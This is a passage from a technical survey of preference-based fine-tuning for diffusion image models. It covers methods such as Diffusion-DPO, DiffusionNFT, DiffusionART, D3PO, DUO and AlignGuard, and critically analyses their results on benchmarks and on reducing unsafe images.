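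For real images, the table gives each method's win rate against the untuned base model on the same prompts and seeds, averaged over six scores and two sets of prompts.

| Method | SDXL | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | 65.2% | 63.8% |
| Diffusion-DPO with Diffusion-NPO's negative model | 70.0% | – |
| Diffusion-KTO | – | 69.9% |
| PGD | 70.3% | 63.7% |
| cPGD | 70.8% | 68.8% |
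| PGD added to a DPO-tuned model | 74.8% | 66.1% |
| cPGD added to a DPO-tuned model | 71.2% | 71.6% |

On SDXL, both versions beat Diffusion-DPO by about five points but barely beat Diffusion-DPO with a negative model. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, PGD alone did no better than Diffusion-DPO, and Diffusion-KTO, using a single model and ordinary sampling, did slightly better than cPGD. The best results came from adding the new guidance to an already tuned model. This also worked for SDXL tuned with MaPO, where PGD raised the average from 60.8% to 73.6%, even though the guidance came from models trained on plain SDXL.

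Jiang and colleagues also measured how varied the images were and how much they differed from SDXL's own. They report that at suitable guidance strengths both methods gave a better trade-off than Diffusion-DPO. Very high strengths made images less natural and eventually chaotic.

These comparisons don't isolate the value of the dispreferred images. For cPGD, the direct test would be to replace the copy trained on dispreferred images with the original model, which gives $\varepsilon_{\text{ref}}+w(\varepsilon_{+}-\varepsilon_{\text{ref}})$ and uses only preferred images. The main comparisons don't include this version, so some of cPGD's gain could come from exaggerating what the model learned from preferred images.

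The extra predictions also slow sampling. PGD doubles the time per image, and cPGD needs a third network. Jiang and colleagues show that a single model can be trained to reproduce the effect of the guidance. They also tried a shortcut without further training, in which they moved the original weights an adjustable amount along the direction $\eta$ that preference training had taken, then sampled as usual. On Pick-a-Pic prompts, this single model had an average win rate of 76.9%, compared with 66.3% for Diffusion-DPO and about 69% for PGD with separate predictions. If that result holds up, taking a longer step in the direction found by ordinary preference training may provide much of what these methods gain from a second model.

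## Training on the model's own good and bad images

Most of the methods described so far learn from a fixed set of images, which becomes less useful as the model improves. Online training uses new images in each round. The current model generates several pictures for every prompt, a reward model or an automatic test scores them, and an update moves the model toward the high-scoring pictures and away from the low-scoring ones. The next round starts from the updated model, so the negative examples are always recent bad outputs from the model itself. Yoon and colleagues saw the benefit of fresh negatives when they removed faces from pictures of tench.

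People can't label images fast enough for this training, so the scores come from networks such as PickScore, whose flaws a model can learn to exploit, or from automatic tests. One such test, GenEval, checks objects, counts, colours and positions. Another common test measures how accurately the text in an image matches the words the prompt asked for.

### Learning from sampling steps or from finished images

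Flow-GRPO, an online method from May 2025, trains on the steps of the sampling process. A flow model's sampler normally adds no noise, so each step has only one possible outcome. Flow-GRPO adds a little noise at every step, so the outcome follows a Gaussian distribution and the program can calculate its probability. It generates a group of images for one prompt and subtracts the group's average score from each image's score. It then makes all the steps that led to an image more likely if the image scored above the average, and less likely if it scored below.

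This requires storing the intermediate states of every sampling run, and it rules out faster samplers that add no noise. Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026) also argue in *DiffusionART* that the method learns slowly because each step's update depends on the final score, which that step only partly influences.

*DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) needs only the finished images and their scores. It adds fresh noise to the images, as ordinary training does, and fits velocities to them. Any sampler can therefore produce the images, and it doesn't need to estimate an image's probability.

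### From scores to good and bad distributions

DiffusionNFT first converts each raw score $R$ into a number between 0 and 1:

$$r=\frac12+\frac12\,\text{clip}\left(\frac{R-\bar R}{Z},\,-1,\,1\right)$$

Here $\bar R$ is the average score of the images for that prompt, and $Z$ sets the scale, for example as the standard deviation of all scores. The clipping limits the fraction to the range from −1 to 1. Suppose four images have an average score of 0.6 and $Z=0.4$:

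| Raw score | Difference from average | $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.3 | 0.875 |
| 0.7 | +0.1 | 0.625 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | −0.4 | 0 |

The method treats $r$ as the probability that the image is good, so the second image counts as 62.5% good and 37.5% bad. This reduces one problem with pairs, because two lighthouse pictures with nearly equal scores both get an $r$ close to 0.5 and each has little effect on the model. But the scores are still relative, so if every portrait of the pianist has mangled hands, the least mangled ones count as mostly good.

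Weighting the old model's images by $r$ and by $1-r$ gives two distributions:

$$p_+(x\mid c)\propto r\,p_{\text{old}}(x\mid c),\qquad p_-(x\mid c)\propto(1-r)\,p_{\text{old}}(x\mid c)$$

The "old model" is the copy that generated the current round's images. The distribution $p_+$ has the same form as the target that Abdolmaleki and colleagues derived for learning from rejected outputs. Training only on images drawn from $p_+$ would be simpler and in theory already raises the average score, but Zheng and colleagues wanted to use $p_-$ as well.

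### Why good and bad images give the same direction

For a noisy picture $x_t$, the network learns to predict the average velocity of the finished pictures that could lie beneath it. Let $v^+$ be this average for images from $p_+$, let $v^-$ be the average for images from $p_-$, and let $\alpha$ be the average value of $r$ among the pictures that could lie beneath $x_t$. Every image is partly good and partly bad, so the old model's prediction should be a mixture of the two averages:

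$$v_{\text{old}}=\alpha\,v^++(1-\alpha)\,v^-$$

Rearranging this equation in two ways gives

$$\Delta=\alpha\,(v^+-v_{\text{old}})=(1-\alpha)\,(v_{\text{old}}-v^-)$$

Both expressions equal $\alpha(1-\alpha)(v^+-v^-)$. So $v_{\text{old}}$ lies on the line between $v^-$ and $v^+$, and moving toward the good images means moving in the same direction as moving away from the bad ones.

For example, suppose a velocity is a single number, with $\alpha=0.25$, $v^+=2$ and $v^-=0$. The old model predicts $0.25\times2+0.75\times0=0.5$. The first expression gives $\Delta=0.25\times1.5=0.375$, and the second also gives $0.75\times0.5=0.375$.

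### The two-part loss

DiffusionNFT doesn't train separate models of good and bad images. It trains one network, $v_\theta$, through two combinations of its prediction with the old model's:

$$v_\theta^+=v_{\text{old}}+\beta(v_\theta-v_{\text{old}}),\qquad v_\theta^-=v_{\text{old}}-\beta(v_\theta-v_{\text{old}})$$

With $u$ for the true velocity of a noised image, $\varepsilon-x_0$, the loss is

$$L=\mathbb{E}\big[\,r\,\|v_\theta^+-u\|^2+(1-r)\,\|v_\theta^--u\|^2\,\big]$$

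When $\beta=1$, $v_\theta^+$ is the network's own prediction and $v_\theta^-$ is its reflection through $v_{\text{old}}$. Fitting the reflection to bad images moves the network's prediction away from them. Training lowers the errors of both predictions, so the loss has a minimum and avoids the runaway growth caused by raising an error directly.

In the example, the positive part is $0.25\,(v_\theta-2)^2$ plus a constant, which is lowest at 2. The mirror image of $v_\theta$ is $1-v_\theta$, so the negative part is $0.75\,(1-v_\theta)^2$ plus a constant, which is lowest at 1. Their sum is lowest at 1.25. Zheng and colleagues prove the general formula:

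$$v^*=v_{\text{old}}+\frac{2}{\beta}\,\Delta$$

Here the update gives $0.5+2\times0.375=1.25$. It resembles guidance because it adds a multiple of a difference to an existing prediction. But training builds the change into the weights, so sampling doesn't require a separate negative model.

Lowering $\beta$ makes the update more aggressive. In the example, the optimum is 2 with $\beta=0.5$, which equals $v^+$, and 8 with $\beta=0.1$, which is far beyond $v^+$. Zheng and colleagues used $\beta$ values of 1 and 0.1, the smaller one for faster gains. Training moves only part of the way to the optimum before new images arrive, which presumably limits the overshoot.

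Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Anchors Shift the Target*, identify a cost of making the negative part safe in this way. For each image, the loss is equivalent to fitting the network to the target

$$v_{\text{old}}+\frac{2r-1}{\beta}\,(u-v_{\text{old}})$$

The network should learn the true velocity $u$ from a fairly good image with $r=0.75$. With $\beta=1$, the target is halfway from $v_{\text{old}}$ to $u$, and with $\beta=0.1$, it is five times as far from $v_{\text{old}}$ as $u$ is. The protection against runaway negatives therefore distorts what the network learns from good images. Cao and colleagues' own method uses $u$ as the target for good images and gives bad ones a push that doesn't grow as the network moves away. In a text-rendering test, it matched the 0.94 accuracy of their best version of the DiffusionNFT rule and had a higher ImageReward score, 0.83 against 0.67.

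After each round, the old model moves part of the way toward the trained one:

$$\theta_{\text{old}}\leftarrow\eta\,\theta_{\text{old}}+(1-\eta)\,\theta$$

With $\eta=0$, the two become identical after every round. Zheng and colleagues found that this gave fast early progress followed by collapse, while values close to 1 made training stable but very slow. They usually started $\eta$ near zero and raised it to 0.5, but training on text rendering was unstable until they let $\eta$ rise to 0.999.

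### Speed and side effects

Zheng and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a rectified-flow model with 2.5 billion parameters. Each training round used 48 prompts, with 24 images per prompt and no classifier-free guidance. The model's GenEval score rose from 0.24 to 0.98 within 1,000 steps, while the released Flow-GRPO model scored 0.95 after more than 5,000 steps and needed guidance.

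An appendix compares the two methods more evenly, starting both from the model without guidance. Each row of the table shows a separate training run for each method, with the number of steps in brackets.

| Trained on | Untuned, no guidance | Untuned, with guidance | Flow-GRPO | DiffusionNFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.97 (4,000) | 0.98 (1,000) |
| text accuracy | 0.12 | 0.59 | 0.96 (1,000) | 0.97 (150) |
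| PickScore | 20.51 | 22.34 | 23.62 (4,000) | 24.03 (2,000) |

The final scores are close, so the advantage is mostly speed. Zheng and colleagues report that DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times as efficient in running time. Measuring from the starting score of 0.24 overstates the improvement, because ordinary guidance alone raises the score to 0.63.

Training on one score can harm others. The model trained on GenEval scored 0.36 on text accuracy and 0.68 on ImageReward, compared with 0.59 and 0.85 for the untuned model with guidance. Training on five scores in stages avoided most of this harm. After 1,700 steps, the model scored 0.94 on GenEval and 0.91 on text accuracy. It also scored 1.49 on ImageReward, which was not a training target.

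Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the text-rendering experiment in *GuidanceNFT* and found larger side effects. The model could spell the requested words while leaving out the rest of the scene. Text accuracy reached 0.97, but without guidance GenEval fell from 0.28 to 0.04 and ImageReward from −0.59 to −1.68.

An independent comparison by Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026), *FewStepRL*, supports the claim that DiffusionNFT is fast. They adapted several online methods to few-step generators and tested them in one codebase. Methods that used the scorer's gradient worked best when it was practical to compute. Otherwise, methods based on DiffusionNFT generally reached high scores in relatively few rounds. Cao and colleagues got a weaker result on GenEval, where DiffusionNFT reached 0.82 after 200 steps and two related methods reached 0.93 and 0.94. However, they used the same $\eta$ schedule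 for every method, and it differed from the one Zheng and colleagues had used. Developers have also adopted DiffusionNFT for new image models, including those in *SeFi-Image* (2026) and *Lens* (2026).

### Removing one part of the loss

Zheng and colleagues also trained without the negative part, and the scores collapsed almost immediately. They concluded that negative signals are essential in online training of diffusion models. This looks like much stronger evidence that negative examples help than the results on Pick-a-Pic, where training Stable Diffusion 1.5 on preferred images alone worked better than Diffusion-DPO.

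But they didn't try the negative part alone. When $\beta=1$, the old model appears only in the negative part, so removing that part removes a restraint as well as the negative feedback. The positive part also differs from training on good images only, because it still imitates an average image, with half the weight it gives the best ones.

Wan and colleagues ran the missing experiment in October 2026, setting the old model equal to the current one after every round and training with the positive part, the negative part or both. Training collapsed with either part alone, but the model learned well at first with both. This is puzzling because the proof gives both parts the same direction, so either one should be enough if the proof described real training.

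### The force behind the collapse

The proof assumes that the old model exactly predicts the average velocity of noised copies of its own images. Real models don't, partly because a sampler with a limited number of steps only roughly follows the predicted velocities. Let $v_{\text{fwd}}$ be the true average velocity for the model's own images, and let $e=v_{\text{fwd}}-v_{\text{old}}$ be the gap.

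At the start of a round, the trained and old models are identical. For one noised image, the positive part then pushes the prediction by $r(u-v_{\text{old}})$ and the negative part by $-(1-r)(u-v_{\text{old}})$, apart from a common factor. Averaging over all the images that could lie beneath the same noisy picture gives

$$F_+=g+q\,e,\qquad F_-=g-(1-q)\,e,\qquad F_++F_-=2g+(2q-1)\,e$$

Wan and colleagues write $q$ for the $\alpha$ above, and $g$ for the covariance between $r$ and $u$. It measures how the velocity changes as the score rises, and equals $\Delta$ when there is no gap. The positive part therefore adds a pull toward the average of all the model's own images, and the negative part adds a push away from it, regardless of which ones scored well.

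The table shows the effect when $v^+-v^-=2$, as in the earlier example, and the gap is 1. Positive numbers mean movement toward the good images.

| $q$ | $g$ | Positive part | Negative part | Both parts | Both parts without a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.625 | −0.375 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.375 | 1.125 | 0.125 | 1.25 | 0.75 |

In the top row, the negative part alone moves the prediction toward the bad images, and the combined push is a third of what it should be. In the bottom row, the combined push is too strong. The last two columns have the same average, so the errors in the top and bottom rows cancel when averaged over all three rows.

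Subtracting the average score has a similar effect in real training. If no scores are clipped, $q$ then averages one half for each prompt, but it still varies from one noisy picture to another. The gap varies too, so the errors may not cancel even on average. Pure noise contains no information about the original image, so $q$ is exactly one half and the extra force disappears. As the noise decreases, $q$ moves toward 0 or 1, and the gap gets more weight.

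Liu and colleagues independently derived the same extra term and tested the effect of removing it. They fitted a second network to the model's own images to estimate $v_{\text{fwd}}$, then used the estimate to correct the old model's prediction in both parts of the loss. When Stable Diffusion 3.5 generated its training images with guidance, ordinary DiffusionNFT lost GenEval reward and collapsed, while the corrected version kept improving. This is good evidence that the gap can ruin training. But guidance widens the gap, and DiffusionNFT normally trains without it, so the experiment doesn't prove that the gap also explains why training collapses with either part of the loss alone.

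Cao and colleagues found the same collapse in another setup but explain it differently. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 to render text using only images that scored above average. Training collapsed even with a penalty for moving away from the original model. They argue that without a push against poor images, the model keeps reinforcing its own failures. The two explanations may overlap, since both describe a model damaged by imitating its own output, and neither paper tests one against the other. Cao and colleagues also tried reversing the sign of the error for low-scoring images without limiting how large the error could grow, and training collapsed again.

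### Why the old model has to lag behind

Even with both parts, Wan and colleagues' training eventually collapsed when the old model did not lag behind the trained one. They attribute the benefit of a lag to the loss term $\beta^2\|v_\theta-v_{\text{old}}\|^2$, which pulls the trained model back toward the old one. This pull is zero when the two models are identical.

Two experiments support their account. In the first, they still used a lagging model to generate the images but removed it from the training target, and training collapsed. In the second, they used no lag between rounds but split each round's images into two batches and updated the model on each. The model had changed by the second update, so the pull was no longer zero. Training remained stable throughout the test but was 15.2 times slower.

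The right amount of lag is hard to predict. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, DiffusionNFT's PickScore fell to 17.06, below the untuned model's 19.94, when $\eta$ was 0.9 from the start. It rose to 22.25 when $\eta$ began near zero and increased to 0.9. Zheng and colleagues found that a long lag made training slow but stable, so the effect of lag seems to depend on the rest of the setup.

### What the negative examples contribute

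These results weaken the claim that negative examples carry essential information. Removing either the positive or the negative part caused a collapse, even though in theory both give the same direction, so the collapse doesn't show that the missing part held unique information. A better explanation is that the negative part mainly balances an unwanted force in the positive part. EruDiff's updates on failures alone fit this explanation because they alternated with updates that gave the model something to imitate.

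Low-scoring images still matter, because $g$ is a covariance and can't be calculated from images that all have the same score. The direction comes from comparing better and worse images. Removing the negative part doesn't remove this comparison, since the positive part still gives low-scoring images less weight. So the single-part experiments don't measure what the model would lose without any information about bad images. Cao and colleagues discarded the low-scoring images, but this also removed the balancing push, so their result can't separate the two effects.

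*Newton Matching for Generative Modeling* (2026) shows that DiffusionNFT's loss estimates this covariance after subtracting a constant baseline from each score. A baseline that varied with the noisy picture could remove the extra force. If training subtracted $q$ from each image's $r$, the average of $(r-q)(u-v_{\text{old}})$ would be exactly $g$, whatever the gap. Nobody knows $q$ for every noisy picture, though a network might learn to estimate it. It would also be useful to test whether training with the positive part alone is stable after applying Liu and colleagues' correction. If it is, that would suggest the negative part had only been supplying balance.

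### DiffusionART's remedy

Wan and colleagues remove the extra force by leaving the true velocity $u$ out of the training target. Their method, DiffusionART, first combines all $K$ images for a prompt into a single direction:

$$C=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^K(R_i-\bar R)(x_i-\bar x),\qquad G(c)=\frac{C}{\text{RMS}(C)}$$

Here $x_i$ is a finished image, $\bar x$ is the average image, and dividing by the root mean square gives every prompt's direction the same size. With two images, $G(c)$ points from the worse one to the better one. Low-scoring images therefore get a negative weight but no separate loss.

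The method then trains on the noisy states that the sampler actually visited. With velocities pointing from picture to noise, as above, the target for each state is

$$v_{\text{target}}=v_{\text{old}}-G(c)$$

Wan and colleagues define velocity in the opposite direction, so they add $G(c)$. The gap has no effect on the update because the target doesn't contain $u$.

The method uses two updates per round instead of a lagging model. Let $d$ be how far the first update has moved the prediction, in Wan and colleagues' convention. The second update pushes by $G(c)-d$, so it pulls back harder on predictions that have moved farther. As a safeguard, the second update skips a state if its prediction has already moved too far and the push would move it farther.

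Using one direction for the whole prompt is a rough approximation, because a picture with a dog on the left and one with a dog on the right get the same correction at every position. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the shared direction won't suit every state and suggest that the errors can build up. This may be why a version with only one update learned quickly and then slowly got worse.

Another drawback of giving every direction the same size is that DiffusionART pushes from one lighthouse picture to the other at full strength even if their scores are almost the same.

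### Results for DiffusionART

On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, DiffusionART learned about as fast as DiffusionNFT with its tuned lag, and did so without tuning for each task. It reached the scores that Flow-GRPO had after 500 steps in a tenth as many steps on GenEval and about a fifth as many on text accuracy. The larger gains came on FLUX.1-dev, where Wan and colleagues measured these GenEval scores after 500 steps:

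| Method | GenEval |
|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO-Fast | 0.837 |
| DiffusionNFT | 0.849 |
| Flow-DPPO | 0.918 |
| DiffusionART | 0.968 |

Flow-GRPO-Fast is a faster variant of Flow-GRPO, and Flow-DPPO is another method that trains on the sampling steps. Wan and colleagues kept DiffusionNFT's settings from Stable Diffusion 3.5, so the comparison supports the claim that DiffusionNFT needs retuning for each model, but it doesn't show how well the method would do on FLUX after tuning.

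They also trained HunyuanVideo, a video model with 13 billion parameters, on scores for visual quality, motion quality and fit to the prompt. DiffusionART scored 8.97 for visual quality and 4.22 for motion, compared with 6.83 and 2.68 for DiffusionNFT. The two methods scored almost equally on fit to the prompt. The same reward model was used for training and evaluation, so these results mainly show how well each method raised that model's scores.

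DiffusionART can also learn from online comparisons, labeling the winner of each pair 1, the loser 0 and ties one half. In another video experiment, using two videos per prompt took 261 GPU hours and gave a visual-quality score of 12.24, while using eight took 883 hours and gave 12.09. Four videos gave only 10.88, so the scores probably vary a lot between runs, and the small difference between two and eight videos means little.

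All of these results come from Wan and colleagues themselves, and there doesn't seem to be an independent test of DiffusionART yet. Cao and colleagues tested several competing methods but did not include it. Liu and colleagues' work supports the diagnosis of the extra force, but their fix keeps both parts of DiffusionNFT's loss and corrects the old model's prediction.

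## Reducing unsafe and defective images

Training on general preferences alone doesn't make a model safer. Diffusion-DPO and Diffusion-KTO both slightly raised the share of explicit images when trained on Pick-a-Pic. Developers who want fewer images of a particular kind, such as deformed hands or nudity, therefore build training data that targets that kind. They then know why each image was rejected, and people or detectors can count the unwanted images before and after training.

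### D3PO's step-by-step loss

*Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2023) is an early study of this kind. Its method, D3PO, adapts DPO to diffusion models differently from Diffusion-DPO. DPO needs the probability of a whole sampling path. Yang, Tao and colleagues estimate that training through all 20 to 50 steps at once would take more than 100 GB of memory, even with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

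D3PO treats each denoising step as a separate decision, because the program can calculate the probability of a single step directly. The loss compares one step from each of two sampling runs:

$$L_t=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^w_{t-1}\mid x^w_t,c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^w_{t-1}\mid x^w_t,c)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^l_{t-1}\mid x^l_t,c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^l_{t-1}\mid x^l_t,c)}\right)$$

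D3PO trains on one step at a time, which keeps memory use low. People judge only the finished images, so D3PO assumes that every step toward the preferred image was better than the matching step toward the rejected one. With 20 sampling steps, one human choice yields 20 training examples.

This assumption is crude because if an extra finger appears late in sampling, the loss also penalizes the early steps that laid out the hand correctly. The derivation also has a gap, since the paper's formula for the best policy omits D3PO's counterpart to DPO's $\beta\log Z(c)$ term. That term depends on the current noisy image, which the two runs share only at the start, so it would not cancel at later steps.

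Unlike Diffusion-DPO, D3PO needs the noisy states from real sampling runs. It therefore learns from the model's own recent output, and people have to label new images in every round. In the experiments with human labels, the model from each round also became the reference for the next, so nothing kept the model close to the original.

### Hands, anime characters and suggestive prompts

In the first of these experiments, Yang and colleagues had Stable Diffusion 1.5 generate 1,000 images per round from the prompt "1 hand" for five rounds, and marked the deformed hands by eye. They also tested Anything v5, a model for anime characters, on 442 prompts, marking characters with the wrong number of limbs or badly proportioned heads. In the anime test, they ranked every unmarked image above every marked one but did not rank images within either group. Two deformed images therefore never form a pair,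 which avoids the problem with the pianist's portraits. But if all the images for a prompt are deformed, they provide no training signal.

The safety experiment used 14 suggestive phrases, such as "ambiguous beauty", that could produce either harmless or explicit pictures. Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated 1,000 images in each of ten rounds. One person labelled them and another checked the labels.

Results improved in all three experiments. The share of normal hands rose, the share of deformed anime characters fell quickly and then levelled off, and Yang and colleagues report that the tuned model consistently produced safe images. They plot the rates as curves without giving exact numbers. The sample hands after training mostly have the same open-fingered pose, and some are still deformed, so part of the improvement may come from the model drawing fewer poses. The researchers did not test how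 the safety training affected harmless prompts.

A separate experiment tested how well images fit their prompts and included a model fine-tuned only on the preferred images. Sixteen people made the choices used for training, with 4,000 prompts in each of ten rounds. Five raters then compared the results for each of 300 prompts.

| Stable Diffusion 1.5 with | ImageReward | Share of human votes |
|---|---|---|
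| no fine-tuning | 0.04 | 14.7% |
| preferred images only | 0.08 | 11.0% |
| images weighted by a reward model | 0.17 | 18.7% |
| D3PO | 0.27 | 55.7% |

The rejected images probably helped, since training on the preferred ones alone achieved very little. But D3PO, unlike plain fine-tuning, also trains on the sampler's own steps, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rejected images.

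### Edited safe copies in DUO

An unsafe image contains much that a developer wants the model to keep drawing well. If training only raises the denoising error on a photograph of a naked woman in a forest, the model could satisfy that loss by getting worse at drawing women, trees or photographs in general. *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* (Park, Yun and colleagues, 2024) removes this ambiguity with a method called DUO, which pairs each unsafe image with a safe copy of the same scene.

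DUO makes the safe copy by editing the unsafe image, because generating a new one with "dressed" in place of "naked" in the prompt often changes the person and the background too. It first adds noise, three quarters of the way to pure noise, which destroys the detail but leaves the rough layout. It then removes the noise with "dressed" as the prompt and "naked" as the negative prompt. NudeNet, a detector of exposed body parts, checks both images, and the program regenerates any that fail.

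The Diffusion-DPO loss then uses these pairs to push the model toward the safe copy and away from the original. Where the two pictures match, the pushes should roughly cancel, leaving mostly the difference in clothing. They cancel only partly because the pictures share coarse features but not fine detail. Using such similar pictures also increases the risk, described earlier, that the error on the preferred image will rise.

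Park and colleagues did find that the loss alone damaged the model too much. They added a term that compares the model with its frozen copy on pure noise:

$$L_{\text{DUO}}=L_{\text{Diffusion-DPO}}+\lambda\,\|\varepsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_T)-\varepsilon_\theta(x_T)\|^2$$

Because pure noise contains no trace of any picture, the extra term can keep the beginning of sampling from changing without protecting the visible features that training is meant to remove. At a small $\beta$, ordinary pictures became unrecognisable without the term but remained plausible with it. The paper's formula appears to give this term the wrong sign, which would reward changes to the model's output on pure noise.

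Reducing nudity took very little data. The researchers made 256 pairs with Stable Diffusion 1.4, but using more than 64 brought little further benefit. They trained only LoRA matrices and left the layers that read the prompt unchanged, so that the effect would depend less on how a user words a request. Violence was harder to reduce because it takes many forms. The researchers split it into blood, suffering, guns and horror, made 64 pairs for each, trained four sets of matrices and merged them.

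### What DUO cost on harmless prompts

Park and colleagues compared DUO with three erasure methods on the same base model. ESD retrains a model to predict the same noise whether or not the prompt contains the unwanted term. UCE uses a formula to edit the weights that connect the prompt to the picture, and SPM adds very small adapters. The table gives the Fréchet inception distance (FID), where lower is better, for 30,000 captions from COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs.

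| Stable Diffusion 1.4 with | FID after removing nudity | FID after removing violence |
|---|---|---|
| no fine-tuning | 13.52 | 13.52 |
| ESD | 14.07 | 16.87 |
| UCE | 13.95 | 14.04 |
| SPM | 14.05 | 13.53 |
| DUO, milder setting | 13.65 | 13.37 |
| DUO, stronger setting | 13.59 | 18.28 |

NudeNet detected no nudity in nearly 90% of the images DUO generated from prompts written to elicit it. Removing nudity hardly worsened FID, but removing violence at the stronger setting worsened it more than any of the erasure methods did. Even at that setting, GPT-4o detected violence more often than NudeNet detected nudity.

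Park and colleagues also report that after they removed blood, the model could still draw ketchup, tomato sauce and strawberry jam. They warn that removal may still harm images of harmless things that look very similar to the unwanted content. DUO also worked on Stable Diffusion 3, where FID improved slightly, from 21.83 to 21.26 or 20.49 depending on the setting.

The erasure comparison is fairly even, since all the methods start from the same model and remove the same kind of content. However, DUO receives image pairs, while the others use text. The study doesn't include a model trained only on the safe copies, so it can't show how much the unsafe images contributed.

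### Paired captions in AlignGuard

Editing images one theme at a time would be slow for hundreds of kinds of harm. *AlignGuard* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) automates the whole process with a language model. The method was first called SafetyDPO, and later papers still use that name.

Their dataset, CoProV2, starts from 723 harmful concepts in seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. The language model writes a caption for each concept, then rewrites it to remove the harm while changing as little else as possible. The image model to be trained generates an image from each caption, and the safe image is always the preferred one. This produced 23,690 pairs without human labels, of which 15,690 were for training.

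Each pair appears in the loss twice. Writing $x^s$ and $x^u$ for the safe and unsafe images, and $c^s$ and $c^u$ for their captions, the loss is

$$L=L_{\text{DPO}}(x^s\succ x^u\mid c^u)+L_{\text{DPO}}(x^s\succ x^u\mid c^s)$$

The first part trains the model to produce a safe picture when given a harmful caption. On its own, this would also train the model to ignore captions, so the second part pairs the same safe pictures with the harmless captions they match.

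Liu and colleagues tested several alternatives on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Their unsafe rate is the share of images from harmful prompts flagged by two detectors, NudeNet and Q16 (a general classifier of inappropriate images). They computed FID and CLIP scores on images generated from 3,000 COCO captions.

| Training | Unsafe rate | FID | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe picture preferred, both parts of the loss | 7% | 70.96 | 32.32 |
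| safe picture preferred, first part only | 16% | 74.82 | 30.78 |
| unsafe picture behind a warning sign preferred | 16% | 70.01 | 33.05 |
| black image preferred | 21% | 85.38 | 31.22 |

The rejected images are the same in every row, so the result depends heavily on what the model learns to draw instead. A black image differs from the unsafe one in every respect, so comparing the two does not show which part was harmful.

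AlignGuard makes its pairs by generating a new image from a changed caption, a method Park and colleagues had rejected. It has about 60 times as many training pairs as DUO, so accidental differences in people and backgrounds may average out. Neither study compared the two kinds of pair with everything else held equal.

### Training by category and merging

Adding more concepts made a single model perform worse. Liu and colleagues suggest that the task becomes too varied, since a knife is harmless in a kitchen but unacceptable in a scene of harassment. They therefore trained a separate set of LoRA matrices for each of seven categories, then merged the sets. They ran 100 unsafe prompts through each set, counted how often each set had the strongest response at each neuron, and copied that neuron from the set with the highest count.

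The merged model had an unsafe rate of 7%. A single set trained on all the categories together had rates between 16% and 22%, depending on the category. Averaging the seven sets gave a rate of 14%, with slightly better FID and CLIP scores than the more elaborate merge.

The separate sets were less specialised than their names suggest. Training against hate reduced unsafe images in the sexual category to 11%, while training against sexual content reduced them only to 16%. Liu and colleagues think the categories share visual features. Blood, for instance, appears in images of both violence and self-harm.

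Larger matrices made the model safer but worse at ordinary pictures. Raising their rank, which sets their size, from 4 to 16 cut the unsafe rate from 7% to 3% and worsened FID from 70.96 to 77.67. The effect of dataset size is harder to interpret. The unsafe rate was 10% with a tenth of the data, 17% with half, and 7% with all of it. The rise at half the data suggests that results vary considerably between training runs, though Liu and colleagues read the figures as a benefit of more data.

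### AlignGuard against concept erasure

The table shows unsafe rates on CoProV2 and on two sets of human-written prompts, I2P and Unsafe Diffusion. SLD steers sampling away from unsafe content without changing the model's weights.

| Model and method | CoProV2 | I2P | Unsafe Diffusion | FID | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, untuned | 51% | 36% | 52% | 69.77 | 33.52 |
| SLD | 27% | 19% | 30% | 71.45 | 32.24 |
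| ESD, seven category names | 22% | 25% | 21% | 72.98 | 29.61 |
| UCE, seven category names | 33% | 30% | 38% | 72.01 | 32.01 |
| ESD, all 723 concepts | 10% | 18% | 12% | 117.29 | 19.01 |
| UCE, all 723 concepts | 2% | 25% | 3% | 245.36 | 3.06 |
| AlignGuard | 7% | 11% | 16% | 70.96 | 32.32 |
| SDXL, untuned | 49% | 31% | 47% | 68.90 | 35.60 |
| AlignGuard | 9% | 8% | 11% | 75.20 | 34.67 |

UCE with all 723 concepts had the lowest unsafe rate on CoProV2 because it had largely lost the ability to depict anything. An unsafe rate is therefore of little use without a measure of ordinary image quality.

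The erasure methods received either seven words or a list so long that they failed, while AlignGuard learned from thousands of images. The comparison is good evidence that preference training can handle many concepts at once, but it doesn't show that such training would beat erasure on a single concept. AlignGuard also worsened SDXL's FID by more than six points. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, it reduced the unsafe rate from 51% to 12%, with a smaller change in FID.

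Liu and colleagues also tested 8,000 prompts about 200 concepts that were not in the training data. The rate of unsafe images fell from 41% to 6% on Stable Diffusion 1.5. On four sets of prompts written to elicit unsafe images, it fell from 43–67% to 7–12%. Like DUO, the study lacks a baseline trained only on the safe pictures.

*Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* later retrained the method on a different dataset and found a much smaller effect. On CoProV2, the method lowered the unsafe rate of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 43.2% to 36.3%. SLD, which doesn't train the image model, reached 22.2% at a stronger setting than Liu and colleagues had used.

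The retraining used images from the newer FLUX.1-dev, whereas AlignGuard normally learns from images made by the model it is correcting. This difference could explain some of the gap, since fresh examples of a model's own faults have worked better in other work. But the new data can't explain the whole gap unless AlignGuard is very sensitive to it, because the original version also did well on prompts quite unlike its training captions.

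### Limits that depend on the user

All the methods above apply the same safety limit to every user. *Personalized Safety Alignment* (PSA) makes the limit depend on a user profile, so the profile also determines which image in a pair is dispreferred.

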